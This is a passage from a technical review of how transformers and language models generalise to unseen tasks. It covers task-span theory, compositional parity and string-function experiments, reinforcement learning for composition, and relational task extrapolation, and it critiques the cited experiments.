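A fourth transformer trained on all three classes. On four new kinds of function, including square roots and cubics, it did about as well as the best of the three specialised models. Wang and colleagues call this a low-test-error preference, where "test error" means the error on the examples in the prompt. They prove a version of it for an idealised model whose training tasks form several clusters. For two clusters α and β, the ratio of their weights in the prediction is

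(prior weight of α / prior weight of β) × exp(I + F).

F is positive or zero if α's function fits the examples at least as well as β's. I depends on the inputs and favours the cluster whose training inputs were more like those in the prompt. The prior weights remain in the formula, so a function with zero prior weight still has zero weight after the examples, however well it fits them.

Some apparent successes on new tasks may also depend on familiar functions. Language models can classify sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for positive and "bar" for negative. Wang and colleagues reproduced this ability in small transformers by training them on many different labels. The models could find a similar example in the prompt and copy its label, even if the label was new. They failed when the rule that sorted the inputs changed from linear to quadratic, although the correct labels were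 in the prompt.

Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024, showed a similar tendency. One task was to reverse the letters of a word's antonym, so that "hot" would become "dloc". The model more often reversed the original word instead. It also did little better than chance at learning a random linear rule that assigned words to ten labels, although a small transformer trained on this task could do it. Examples alone may therefore not be enough to teach an unfamiliar rule, but these results are weak evidence about much stronger current models.

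The two groups use "out-of-distribution" for different kinds of novelty. All the tasks in the cap experiment are linear, whereas Wang and colleagues changed the class of function and treated new linear weights as in-distribution. A transformer trained on a wide cap may be selecting the best-fitting function from those it has learned to fit, which include linear functions that never occurred in training. Training on a narrow cap leaves a much smaller set. Neither set contains a quadratic function, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that more variety within the training class did not help with other classes.

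### The span of the training tasks

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, give a mathematical account of which new tasks training can reach. They analyse a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention that doesn't convert scores into shares. From n examples, it in effect calculates

c = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ) / n

and predicts x · Ac for a new input x, where A is a matrix learned in training. With standard normal inputs, c approaches the true weight vector w as n grows. Training on long prompts leads to a matrix that preserves the directions the training tasks used and removes all others.

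Suppose half the training tasks have weights (a, 0, 0) and the other half (0, b, 0). The task (1, 1, 0) has zero probability in training, but A preserves both of its directions, so the prediction is right. For (0, 0, 1), A removes the only direction the task uses, so the model always answers 0. The model predicts correctly for tasks in the span of the training tasks, which includes all their weighted sums, even those with negative coefficients.

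Kwon and colleagues prove that, with long enough prompts, such a model has no avoidable error on any task in the span. If the test tasks come from a q-dimensional space at an angle θ to the span, the error is q sin² θ plus the noise. For q = 10 and no noise, the error is 2.5 at 30 degrees and 10 at 90 degrees, where the model does no better than always answering 0. In experiments with a GPT-2-style transformer, the error also fell to almost zero inside the span but not outside it.

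The same pattern appeared with curves. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025), Kwon and colleagues found that a transformer trained only on multiples of cos(πx) got worse as the test functions included more of cos(2πx) and cos(3πx). When it was trained on multiples of each of the three functions separately, it could handle their sums, because each sum was made of parts it had learned. They found the same for a family of polynomials.

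This explains why a model can solve a linear task outside the cap but not a quadratic one. It is also another reason not to judge a new case only by its distance from the training data. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* proves an upper limit on the error for new tasks that grows with the distance between the training and test task distributions. In the cap experiment above the threshold, the error hardly changed with distance. The two results are compatible because an upper limit can be far above the actual error.

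| Training tasks | New task | In the hull | In the span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 60-degree cap | Length 1, opposite the cap | No | Yes | Fails |
| Linear, 150-degree cap | Length 1, opposite the cap | No | Yes | Succeeds |
| Weights (a, 0, 0) or (0, b, 0), with a and b normal | (1, 1, 0) | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| Linear functions | Quadratic function | No | No | Fails |

In the third row, the new task is in the hull because values from a normal distribution have no upper limit. For example, (1, 1, 0) is halfway between (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). The successes that Kwon and colleagues prove therefore count as interpolation by the hull criterion. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the hull. If a and b had always been between −1 and 1, the new task would be outside the hull, and A would still preserve the same two directions.

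The first two rows show that being in the span is not enough for a real transformer. Even a 15-degree cap spans all ten dimensions, so the theory cannot explain the threshold of 120 degrees. Nor can it explain the regression results of Raventós and colleagues, where 64 tasks were too few even though eight suitable tasks span the whole space of eight weights. This is probably because a single layer of linear attention applies one fixed matrix to every prompt, so it can't store a list of tasks and choose between them. A full transformer can, and seems to need many varied training tasks before it learns a more general method.

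Variety can also speed up training. Kwon and colleagues compare training on a single group of tasks with training on two groups that together cover the same directions and share some of them. With two groups, the shared directions get a stronger signal, so the model learns them first and the others soon after. By their approximation, this shortens the slow early phase of training by at most about 17%. Goddard and colleagues saw a similar order when the training tasks came from a narrow cap. The transformer at first used only the part of each input along the cap's centre, the direction all the training tasks had in common.

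Transformers may not generalise to the whole span of their training functions when those functions come from different classes. One of the new functions that Wang and colleagues tested was the sum of a linear and a quadratic function. Their fourth transformer had trained on both classes, so it should have beaten all the specialised models if it could add what it had learned. Instead, it did about as well as the one trained only on ReLU networks. They also cite 2023 work by Yadlowsky and colleagues, in which transformers struggled with weighted averages of functions from different training classes. The successful sums of cosines combined only three fixed curves, which may be much easier to learn than two classes with 20 weights each.

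## New tasks built from known subtasks

A new task can also be a new chain of familiar operations, such as sorting a list and then reversing it. Ten operations give 100,000 possible chains of five, too many to train on one by one. A model that has learned the ten operations might be able to perform every chain, or it might first need practice with some of them.

### How many training tasks are enough

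Abedsoltan and colleagues describe a task as T steps with D possible subtasks at each step. The descriptor is a list θ = (θ₁, …, θ_T), and each step produces an output from the input and the outputs of the earlier steps:

y_t ~ P_θt(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1)).

Choosing one of D subtasks at each of T steps gives D^T possible tasks. A learner can provably handle all of them after training on about D ln(100DT) tasks. With ten subtasks at each of five steps, that is about 86 of the 100,000 tasks.

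The theorem makes several assumptions:

- **Random tasks:** the n training tasks come uniformly and independently from the whole family.
- **Finite choices:** for each step, the learner starts with a finite list of candidate rules that includes the D real ones.
- **Plenty of data:** the number of examples per training task grows without limit.
- **Distinguishable subtasks:** after the same earlier steps, any two subtasks produce outputs whose total variation distance is at least c.
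- **Worked examples of the new task:** the learner sees at least 2 ln(100Tn) / c² of them, including the output of every step.

Under these conditions, the learner identifies every step of a new task with a probability of at least 98%.

The proof first shows that the training tasks probably include every subtask at every step. One random task lacks a given subtask at a given step with probability 1 − 1/D, so all n tasks lack it with probability (1 − 1/D)^n, which is less than e^(−n/D). There are DT combinations of subtask and step, so the chance that at least one is missing is below DT · e^(−n/D). With n = D ln(100DT), this bound is 1%. The number of steps, T, appears only inside the logarithm, so longer chains need few extra training tasks.

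The learner then works through the new task in order. At each step it compares the known subtasks two at a time and keeps the one that fits the worked examples better. The chance of a wrong choice shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, and the required number of examples is large enough to keep the total chance of error below another 1%.

Random sampling matters only because it makes a missing subtask unlikely. Ten well-chosen tasks could also cover ten subtasks at each of five steps, if each task repeated a different subtask at every step. The theorem establishes only that a suitable learner exists, not that a transformer trained in the usual way will behave like it.

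### Parity with and without written steps

Abedsoltan and colleagues trained small transformers on the parity family from the first section. The models had to infer the hidden positions from solved examples in the prompt. In the chain-of-thought version, each example also gave the running parity after each hidden position.

On 15-bit strings, about 122 training tasks were enough for over 95% accuracy on unseen tasks with either three or seven hidden positions. There are 455 tasks with three hidden positions and 6,435 with seven, so about 6,300 tasks in the larger family were unseen. The researchers measured accuracy on a random sample of 200 of them. For seven positions, the theorem calls for 139 training tasks and 92 worked examples, but the transformers reached this accuracy with 40 examples per prompt.

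Without a chain of thought, the model's accuracy on unseen tasks stayed close to chance no matter how many tasks it trained on. This experiment used 10-bit strings with two hidden positions, which gives only 45 possible tasks.

Written steps reduce the number of choices the model must learn. If the model gives only the final answer, the task has a single step (T = 1), and each set of hidden positions is a separate choice. For seven hidden positions in 15 bits, there are 6,435 choices (D = 6,435). Covering them all would mean training on every task, which leaves no new tasks to generalise to. With written steps, the model needs to learn only 15 choices (D = 15) at each of seven steps (T = 7).

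The steps also make each example more informative. For instance, the string 0100100010 with hidden positions {2, 5, 9} gives running parities of 1, 0, 1. The parity changes at every step, so all three hidden bits must be 1. Since the string contains only three ones, this example alone identifies the task. With only the final answer, 64 of the 120 possible tasks would remain.

However, the comparison does not isolate generalisation to new tasks. Without written steps, the transformers also struggled with new strings from their own training tasks as the number of tasks grew, so they had not learned parity even on those tasks. The experiment also does not show that a model can find the right decomposition, because the chain of thought supplied it.

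Some evidence suggests that the successful models worked by identifying subtasks. A simple linear classifier could predict the hidden position for each step from the model's internal state with 91% to 100% accuracy, including on tasks outside the classifier's training data. This shows that the information was present, but not that the model used it.

Two other families of tasks gave similar results. In one, each task put a plus or a times sign between successive bits, and training on a few hundred tasks was enough to generalise to over 33 million. In the other, each task was to translate a word through a chain of languages, and the number of training tasks needed grew in proportion to the chain's length, faster than the theorem predicts. Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that this is because small errors accumulated from step to step, which the theorem doesn't account for because it assumes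 unlimited training examples.

### The missing pair and the missing position

Two more tests left out particular tasks instead of random ones. Both used 10-bit strings with three hidden positions and a chain of thought. The counts below assume that the hidden positions are in increasing order, as in the paper's examples.

| Left out of training | Tasks left out | Every subtask seen at every step it needs | Accuracy on those tasks |
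|---|---|---|---|
| Positions 4 and 6 together | 8 | Yes | 96.2% |
| Position 5 as the second hidden position | 20 | No | 45.6% |

The missing pair tests composition. To solve the task (1, 4, 6), the model has to use position 4 at the second step and position 6 at the third. Training had included each of these steps in other tasks, such as (1, 4, 5) and (2, 3, 6), so the training tasks still met the theorem's coverage condition. The model combined the two steps successfully.

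The missing position tests an unseen subtask, since no training task required the model to combine the running parity with bit 5 at the second step. An error at this step reverses the final answer, so a model that guesses there can do no better than chance overall. The 100 remaining training tasks exceed the 81 that the theorem requires for this family, but they are not a random sample, and more tasks of the same kind would not include the missing subtask.

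The failure is surprising because position 5 came first in ten training tasks, such as (5, 6, 7), and third in six, such as (1, 2, 5). To a person, "include bit 5" is the same operation at any step, but the transformer did not transfer it to the new step. Whether a subtask counts as known therefore depends on what the model shares between steps, as well as on how a researcher describes the task. This result comes from one position and one small architecture, and another model might share more.

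Both sets of test tasks had zero probability in training, so both lie outside the support of the training distribution. The support criterion alone therefore cannot explain why the model succeeded on one set and failed on the other.

### Running a new task one step at a time

The parity models had to infer all the steps of a new task from examples. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) consider an easier case, in which the model receives the plan. A Bayesian learner can never select a task whose prior probability is zero, but it can select each step of that task if the step is a known task. At every step, the model receives an instruction for that subtask, N solved examples and the current intermediate result. Its output becomes the input to the next step.

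For a plan with K steps, the error is at most

Σ [β_k e^(−α_k N) + ε_k], summed over the K steps.

Here α_k measures how quickly the examples distinguish the right subtask from other known ones, and β_k covers difficulties that do not depend on the number of examples. The last term, ε_k, is the gap between the actual model and an ideal Bayesian learner. More examples reduce the first part of the error but may leave ε_k unchanged. If each of ten steps contributes 1%, the total error is at most 10%. If one of them contributes 30% instead, the limit rises to 39%, so a single weak step can account for most of the error limit in a long plan.

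The choice of examples affects α_k. "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so they do not determine the answer for the United States. In a similar test, Tong and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large language model, to name the sport associated with a country. Its accuracy was 60% with eight examples that pointed to a single rule and 20% with eight ambiguous ones.

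They also trained a small Llama model on six-digit addition and gave it plans for adding seven-digit numbers. To add 1234567 and 7654325, for example, a model can add the first six digits of each to get 888888 and multiply by 10. It then adds the last digits, 7 and 5, and combines the results to get 8888892. This turns a problem with longer inputs into a new combination of familiar operations. The model was more stable from step to step with this kind of plan than with one that used seven-digit additions as intermediate steps. The plan with seven-digit steps did worse than no plan.

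This agrees with the prediction that one unreliable step can make a plan fail. But the researchers gave the model extra training on every operation in the better plan and none on the seven-digit additions. The comparison therefore shows that reliable steps matter, without testing whether errors add up as the formula describes.

Even when a model knows each subtask, working out how to combine them can be hard. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) concludes that a model's success depends on recognising that a task combines basic skills and matching each skill to the right step.

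The subtasks can even be learned by separate models. In *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026) start with a base model that copies text and two specialised versions, one that changes A to B and one that changes C to D. They multiply the specialised models' probabilities for the next token and divide by the base model's, and the combined model makes both changes. The method is provably correct if at most one specialised model differs from the base model at any point in the text, a condition that fails when two skills have to act on the same token.

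### Learning f(g(x)) by reinforcement learning

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, separated learning the subtasks from learning to combine them. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 string functions with meaningless names such as func_16. The model first produced worked answers with the definitions in view. They then trained it on its correct answers with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each name meant.

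In the next stage, the model was trained on nested functions. Suppose f doubles every character and g removes adjacent repeats. Then f(g("hello")) is "hheelloo", but g(f("hello")) is "helo", so the model has to apply the functions in the right order. The researchers trained the model on combinations of one group of functions and tested it on combinations from another group. It had already learned the test functions individually but had not been trained to combine them.

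Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy was below 25% for two nested functions and near zero for three. If each step succeeded independently 90% of the time, accuracy would be 81% for two functions and 73% for three. Errors accumulating at that rate therefore cannot explain the drop, although intermediate strings may also be harder than the original inputs. For problems with three functions, another language model classified over half of the answers as ignoring the composition entirely and over a third as misunderstanding how the functions fitted together.

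Reinforcement learning on pairs, by contrast, raised accuracy from about 5% to 30% for three nested functions and from 1% to 15% for four, even though the model had never practised with more than two. The model no longer ignored the composition, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in applying a single function. Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, on the same pairs. This improved accuracy on three functions by less than 1%.

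Some of the ability carried over to Countdown, a number game in which, for example, a player must make 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that had learned the basic skills of the game scored about 17% on problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on single string functions it scored 20%, and after training that included pairs of string functions it scored 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown training failed completely. Practice in combining subtasks therefore helped in another domain, but only when the model already knew that domain's subtasks.

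The results also suggest that reinforcement learning can do more than make existing answers more likely. With five nested functions, the trained model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. In Fu and Liu's SCAN experiments, by contrast, reinforcement learning hardly increased the number of commands the model could solve within ten attempts. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar pattern on problems with one or two functions, where the lead shrank with more attempts. They argue that a model is unlikely to acquire a skill through reinforcement learning when it can already solve the training problems without it.

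### Reusable reasoning modules

A chain of functions must also pass each result to the right place. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, therefore distinguish two kinds of reusable module: skills, which perform the operations, and routing mechanisms, which determine what each operation receives. In f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)), for example, the routing sends the results of f₁₁ and f₃ to f₇.

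The experiments used 24 of the same string functions and ten routing mechanisms. After fine-tuning on three-step problems, a model scored 4.8% on new four-step problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 14.8% when the model trained on single modules, and to 42.6% when it trained on three-step problems for the same number of training steps. In a separate test, reinforcement learning on three-step problems also improved accuracy on single functions by 43.7%, even though the model had never trained on them separately.

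Kong and colleagues then removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning data. Adding them back as single functions improved performance on deeper combinations only a little, but adding back combinations that contained them restored much of the lost performance. A routing mechanism showed the same pattern. A model therefore seems to need practice using a module in some combinations before it can use that module in new ones.

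Their theory gives a possible reason. It guarantees that known modules will fit together in a new task if training included a compatible example of every local connection between them. This is stricter than the coverage condition for parity, which requires every subtask at every step but not every connection. In parity, each step passes on a single bit that means the same thing whichever positions produced it, which is probably why a model could use positions 4 and 6 together for the first time. A string function may instead pass on brackets or digits that the next function has rarely handled.

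Leaving four functions out of the fine-tuning data lowered accuracy on new three-step combinations from 55% to 36%, even though the later reinforcement learning covered all the functions. Results were best when fine-tuning covered every module and reinforcement learning used combinations that were absent from fine-tuning.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same imbalance in operations on data structures such as arrays and search trees. Training on single operations often improved those operations but did not reliably help with sequences of them, while training on sequences helped with both. The gap was largest when a problem split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. Models trained on single operations solved the parts of these problems almost perfectly, but their accuracy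 fell to near zero on larger whole problems.

One explanation is that a single mistake can spoil every later step. Another is that sequences produce intermediate states that don't appear in training on single operations. He and colleagues matched the number of training steps, which somewhat favours training on sequences because each sequence contains several operations to practise.

Mathematics problems show a similar pattern. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate skills after reinforcement learning, but most of the improvement disappeared when a problem required combining two skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, this raised accuracy by 10 to 29 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the model. An 8-billion-parameter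 model went from 46% to 74%.

### Disagreement about what reinforcement learning adds

These studies agree that practice with combinations helps, but others disagree about which stage of training provides the ability to combine. Ma and Anand (2026) report in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* that it comes from supervised fine-tuning, and that reinforcement learning maintains it without extending it to deeper combinations. They tested language models on writing programs from known operations. A few examples that could not be solved by a shortcut were enough to teach composition, while ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect. A problem that appears to require several operations gives a model no practice in combining them if the model can get the right answer without carrying out every step.

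Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a related conclusion with arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation. Some problems required finding the result of a series of operations, and others the unknown starting number. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on solutions that worked forwards, backwards or both ways, then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems. Models fine-tuned on only one method levelled off at 50% to 60% accuracy, while those fine-tuned on both learned which to use and reached at least 95%. Reinforcement learning produced no new methods, but it did make the models better at carrying out longer chains with a suitable method they already had.

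That improvement is compatible with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model also learned to apply a familiar procedure more times. Llama had probably seen nested function calls in pretraining, so its success does not show that it first learned composition through reinforcement learning. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this uncertainty by pretraining a transformer only on known chains of symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning, the transformer solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. This is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can build new strategies from known steps, at least in a simple artificial language.

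Adding steps and rearranging them can also have different effects. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated the two in Countdown by representing each solution as a tree of operations. After reinforcement learning, models could handle both more numbers and unseen tree shapes. But among solutions of the same depth, they had more trouble with a − (b × (c + d)), where the nested operations are on the right, than with ((a + b) × c) − d, perhaps because they had to write the first number before working out the rest.

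## Predicting an unseen task from how known tasks differ

Learning how known cases differ can help a model that has seen cannon speeds from 30 to 60 predict the trajectory for 65, whereas chaining known operations does not. The model can start from a known case and apply a familiar kind of change. Netanyahu and colleagues developed this approach for single inputs, and Ousherovitch and Wang extended it to whole tasks, so that a model could perform tasks outside the training support.

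### Anchors and differences

Transduction predicts the output for an input x by comparing x with a known example, whereas an ordinary network maps x directly to an output. In Netanyahu and colleagues' version, the model makes its prediction from a training input x′, called the anchor, and the difference Δ = x − x′.

Suppose the training inputs run from 20 to 40, as in several of the experiments, and the model has to predict the output at x = 45. It can use 35 as the anchor x′, with a difference Δ of +10. The model saw both in training, since 35 served as an anchor and many training inputs are 10 apart, such as 22 and 32. But it never saw them together, because 45 is outside the training range. Using an anchor and a difference therefore turns an out-of-support problem in x into an out-of-combination problem in the pair (Δ, x′).

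In training, the model learns to predict each training output from many anchors. At test time, it picks an anchor at random from those whose difference from the new input is close to a difference it has seen. For an input of 45, an anchor of 22 is ruled out because no two training inputs are 23 apart. No anchor is suitable for an input above 60, because the largest training difference is 20. When Netanyahu and colleagues tested increasingly distant inputs, predictions stayed accurate up to a distance beyond the training range about equal to the range's width.

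### The low-rank condition

To predict the output for a new combination, the method also needs an assumption about how anchors and differences interact. Netanyahu and colleagues assume that the output has a bilinear form:

output = f₁(Δ)g₁(x′) + f₂(Δ)g₂(x′) + … + f_p(Δ)g_p(x′).

One network computes the f values from the difference, and another computes the g values from the anchor. The number of products that the function needs, p, is its rank. Some familiar functions have a low rank:

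| Function | Output at x′ + Δ | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2^x | 2^Δ · 2^x′ | 1 |
| sin x | cos Δ · sin x′ + sin Δ · cos x′ | 2 |
| x² | 1 · x′² + 2Δ · x′ + Δ² · 1 | 3 |

The outputs can be arranged in a table with a row for each difference and a column for each anchor. Training fills in some of the cells, and the others can be worked out if the table has low rank. The pairs of numbers in the first section formed such a table with one empty cell. If the table has rank 1, the known row and column determine that the missing value is 10, the result given by multiplication. If the two slots contribute by addition, the table has rank 2, and the model needs a block of known values with at least two rows and two columns.

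Filling in such a table is a standard problem called matrix completion. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) studies how this problem relates to generalisation to new combinations and leaves open whether the results extend to more general patterns of known and missing cells.

Netanyahu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the mean squared error on the test inputs is at most

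training error × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴).

Here M is a limit on the size of the outputs. σ measures how much the known block varies in its weakest direction, and it must be above zero for the block to reveal all p products. κ is larger when training rarely includes the combinations that the test depends on. Even in the best case, κ = 1 and M = σ, the guarantee allows a test error up to 65 times the training error. If M is three times σ, the factor is 5,185, so the guarantee is useful only when the training error is very small.

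In experiments, the method extrapolated repeating functions well, including one whose pattern grew with each repetition, but it did much worse on a polynomial of degree 8. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute the successes to symmetries that give repeating functions a low rank. A polynomial of degree 8 has rank 9, so the model has far more to learn from the known cells.

A simulated robot arm learned to push an object to goals on one side of a table and was then tested on goals on the other side. The average distance from the goal was 0.02 with bilinear transduction and 0.26 with an ordinary network. A network that received the anchor and the difference but had no bilinear structure averaged 0.16, so those inputs alone were not enough to match bilinear transduction. On an easier reaching task, a linear model did as well as bilinear transduction.

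The advantage is usually smaller on measured and calculated properties of real substances. *Known Unknowns* (Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2025) held out the 5% of materials with the highest values of a property, such as stiffness, and trained models on the rest. Transduction had the lowest average error on 10 of 12 properties of solids and on all four properties of molecules. On one dataset, it reduced the error for bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, from 59.3 to 47.4 gigapascals. For elastic anisotropy, the error fell only from 60.0 to 59.8. The theorem does not directly cover this test, because the held-out materials were chosen by the property being predicted, and a material with an extreme property can have an ordinary composition.

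### From inputs to tasks

In the Relational Task Extrapolator (RTE) of Ousherovitch and Wang, the anchor is a whole task and the difference is a transformation from one task to another. For the cannon, the anchor can be the trajectory at speed 60, and the transformation an increase of 5. The prediction for a target task at input x is

Ψ(x, f_anchor, φ),

where f_anchor is the anchor task, φ describes the transformation, and Ψ is a trained network.

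In the cannon demonstration, Ψ receives the horizontal distance, the height of the anchor shot at that distance, and the changes in speed and angle. It then predicts the height of the target shot. At a distance of 200 and an angle of 45 degrees, the correct heights are:

| Speed | Height | Increase from the previous speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43.0 | |
| 55 | 70.3 | 27.2 |
| 60 | 91.0 | 20.7 |
| 65 (target) | 107.1 | 16.1 |

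Training can include the speed steps from 50 to 55 and from 55 to 60, but not the step from 60 to 65. Adding 5 to the speed has less effect when the anchor shot is already fast. A model that repeated the effect of the previous step would predict 111.7, which is too high, so Ψ has to learn how the effect depends on the anchor.

In the demonstration, the ordinary network's predictions levelled off at the edge of the training range and its shot fell short, while the relational network hit the target. However, the straight-line prediction in the second section was also nearly right at 65, so the example illustrates the method but is not a demanding test of it. The training speeds differ by at most 30, so a single step could not reach a speed above 90.

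### How the Extrapolator works

Training repeats three steps:

1. Pick two training tasks, i and j, and an input x.
2. Give Ψ the outputs of task i, the transformation from i to j, and x.
3. Adjust the weights of Ψ so that its prediction is closer to the output of task j.

At test time the target task's descriptor is often unknown, and RTE has only a few solved examples of the task. It therefore uses a simplified version of Task2Vec, a 2019 method, to turn each task into a vector called an embedding. In the experiments on numerical functions, RTE briefly trained a small network on examples of each task, then compressed the network's gradients (the directions in which training would change its weights) into a short list of numbers. If the method works as intended, similar tasks get similar embeddings.

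When tasks vary continuously, as with the cannon's speed, RTE uses the training task with the nearest embedding as the anchor and the difference between the two embeddings as the transformation. For discrete changes, such as adding a term to a polynomial, another network outputs several combinations of anchor and transformation. RTE tests each combination on the solved examples and keeps the one with the lowest error.

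In the version for language models, Ousherovitch and Wang fine-tune a model to answer questions about one task, given a prompt that describes another task (the anchor) and how the two are related (the transformation). At test time, RTE searches through anchors and transformations from the training library and chooses the combination that makes the answers to the solved examples most probable. It does not use embeddings, because they are slow to compute and unreliable for complex tasks.

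### Results in the three regimes

Ousherovitch and Wang tested RTE on new parameter values, longer rules and new compositions. In the table, the oracle is a version of RTE that receives the correct anchor and transformation. The last column gives RTE's improvement over the baseline as a share of the oracle's improvement.

| New task | Baseline | RTE | Oracle | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
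| Steeper quadratics, squared error | 120,000 | 733 | 1,140 | More than all |
| Polynomials of degree 9, squared error | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 39% |
| New pairs of functions, squared error | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 37% |
| Parity with six hidden positions, accuracy | 52.9% | 66.1% | 100% | 28% |
| New pairs of string functions, accuracy | 19.8% | 45.3% | 76.0% | 45% |

The quadratics have the form ax² + bx + c, with a between 0.5 and 2.5 in training and between 2.5 and 3.5 in testing. A baseline given the true parameters did about as badly as the one in the table, with an error of 118,000, so failure to identify the task doesn't explain the table baseline's poor result.

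RTE had a lower error than the oracle on quadratics and on three of the other four kinds of function, so the oracle is not an upper limit on performance in this regime. The 164-fold improvement on quadratics was much larger than on the other kinds, where RTE reduced the error by a factor of 1.6 to 9.6.

In the experiment on new pairs of functions, each function was a polynomial, a sine wave or an S-shaped tanh curve. Training covered six of the nine possible ordered pairs, and the test covered the other three.

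### What produces the gains

Ousherovitch and Wang also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. In this run on quadratics, the baseline had an error of about 105,000 and the full method 1,097. When RTE set the transformation to zero, the error was 1,159, within the margin of uncertainty. When it chose anchors at random from the training tasks, the error was 1,323.

Giving the network a training curve as an anchor, even one chosen at random, removed almost 99% of the baseline's error. The network also receives a few points from the target curve and may be able to rescale the training curve to fit them. Ousherovitch and Wang say that, for simple functions, finding the right anchor accounts for most of the gain and the transformation only refines the result. The result with random anchors suggests that even the choice of anchor matters little for quadratics.

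For polynomials of degree 9, the anchor mattered much more. The error was 1.38 for the baseline in this run, 0.73 for the full method and 4.67 with random anchors. Setting the new coefficient to zero gave an error of 0.81, so the transformation again added little.

For new pairs of functions, the network beat the baseline only when the candidates were checked against the solved examples. Its error was 0.58 with this check and 0.68 without it, compared with 0.65 for the baseline. The error rose to 1.11 when the network received random functions instead of suitable ones.

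These results support the idea that a suitable known task helps a model with an unknown one. They are much weaker evidence that the networks learned transformations they could reuse on new tasks.

### Parity with six hidden positions

The parity experiment used 8-bit strings. Training tasks had two to five hidden positions, and the test covered all 28 tasks with six. The parity of six positions is the parity of five of them combined with the sixth bit. Writing 0 and 1 as +1 and −1 makes this combination a product, so the task has rank 1. In theory, parity should therefore be among the tasks best suited to the method.

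The prompt for the fine-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B, contained the anchor task's answer for the current string, the value of the extra bit and an instruction to XOR them (answer 1 if exactly one of the two is 1). The oracle's perfect score therefore shows only that the model could XOR two given bits.

RTE's errors must then come mainly from choosing the wrong anchor or bit. If the model always answers correctly after a correct choice and is right half the time after a wrong one, an accuracy of 66.1% means that RTE chose correctly about 32% of the time. According to the caption of the results table, RTE "perfectly recovers the structure", but only the oracle does so.

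Too few solved examples could explain many of these errors. If the library contains every task with two to five hidden positions, RTE can combine any of 210 anchors with any of 8 bits. These 1,680 combinations produce 246 different parities. Each random example eliminates about half of the wrong parities, so about eight wrong ones would still fit after five examples.

The baseline was also weak because it had to answer without a chain of thought. In the parity experiments of Abedsoltan and colleagues, adding a chain of thought turned failure into success. Their test tasks had as many hidden positions as the training tasks, so the result does not show that a chain of thought would solve this harder test. But it does mean that the baseline's 52.9% is a poor measure of what a model can do without RTE.

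### String functions

The string experiment used 33 functions, such as reversing a string or removing its vowels, which can be combined into 1,089 ordered pairs. Ousherovitch and Wang fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 80% of the pairs and tested it on 200 others. The baseline was given three solved examples of each new pair and scored 19.8%. A stronger baseline, which wrote out its reasoning and took the most common of 16 answers, scored 30.2%. RTE scored 45.3%, closing a third of the gap between the stronger baseline and the oracle.

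For each candidate pair, RTE's prompt showed what both functions did to strings from the solved examples, which was information the baselines lacked. The system has to be able to run the functions to produce these demonstrations. An ordinary program with the same access could run all 1,089 pairs on the three examples and keep those that gave the right answers, without a language model. The comparison therefore shows that a search with access to the functions helps a model, but not that RTE learns more from the same information.

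Even with the correct functions in its prompt, the model made mistakes on 24% of the test problems. Assuming the wrong functions always lead to a wrong answer, RTE found a suitable pair about 60% of the time. Failures to find the right functions and mistakes in applying them therefore each caused a substantial share of the errors.

### Reachable targets and labelled relations

RTE can work only if the target is reachable, meaning that training contains a suitable anchor and transformation. The cannon model can add 5 to a speed of 60 because training included other increases of 5. If the target also depended on wind and no training task did, RTE would have no transformation to apply.

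For discrete changes, RTE also needs labels that specify how the training tasks are related, for example that one task consists of another followed by reversing the string. The ordinary baselines do not use these labels, so part of RTE's advantage may come from the extra supervision.

Ousherovitch and Wang tried to reduce this requirement in the string experiment. The model inferred how each training task was composed by finding the functions that best explained its examples, and then trained on the inferred labels. This cycle only works if the model has already learned something about the functions. Accuracy was 40.6% when the model first trained on the single functions, and 41.7% when it started with a quarter of the correct labels. Both figures are four or five points below the accuracy with full labelling, but with only 200 test pairs the difference could be due to chance. The results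 suggest that the method does not need complete labels, though both versions still relied on some information about the functions.

The theory has a similar gap. Ousherovitch and Wang adapt the error bound for transduction to tasks, adding a factor for how quickly the outputs change with the descriptor. The bound applies when a suitable anchor and transformation are available, and does not cover the chance of failing to find them. That failure accounted for nearly all the errors in the parity experiment.

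### Taking several steps

If a distant target needs a larger change than any in training, RTE can divide the change into smaller steps and use each predicted curve as the anchor for the next. The tasks in between have no solved examples, so RTE estimates them by interpolating between the anchor's values and the target's.

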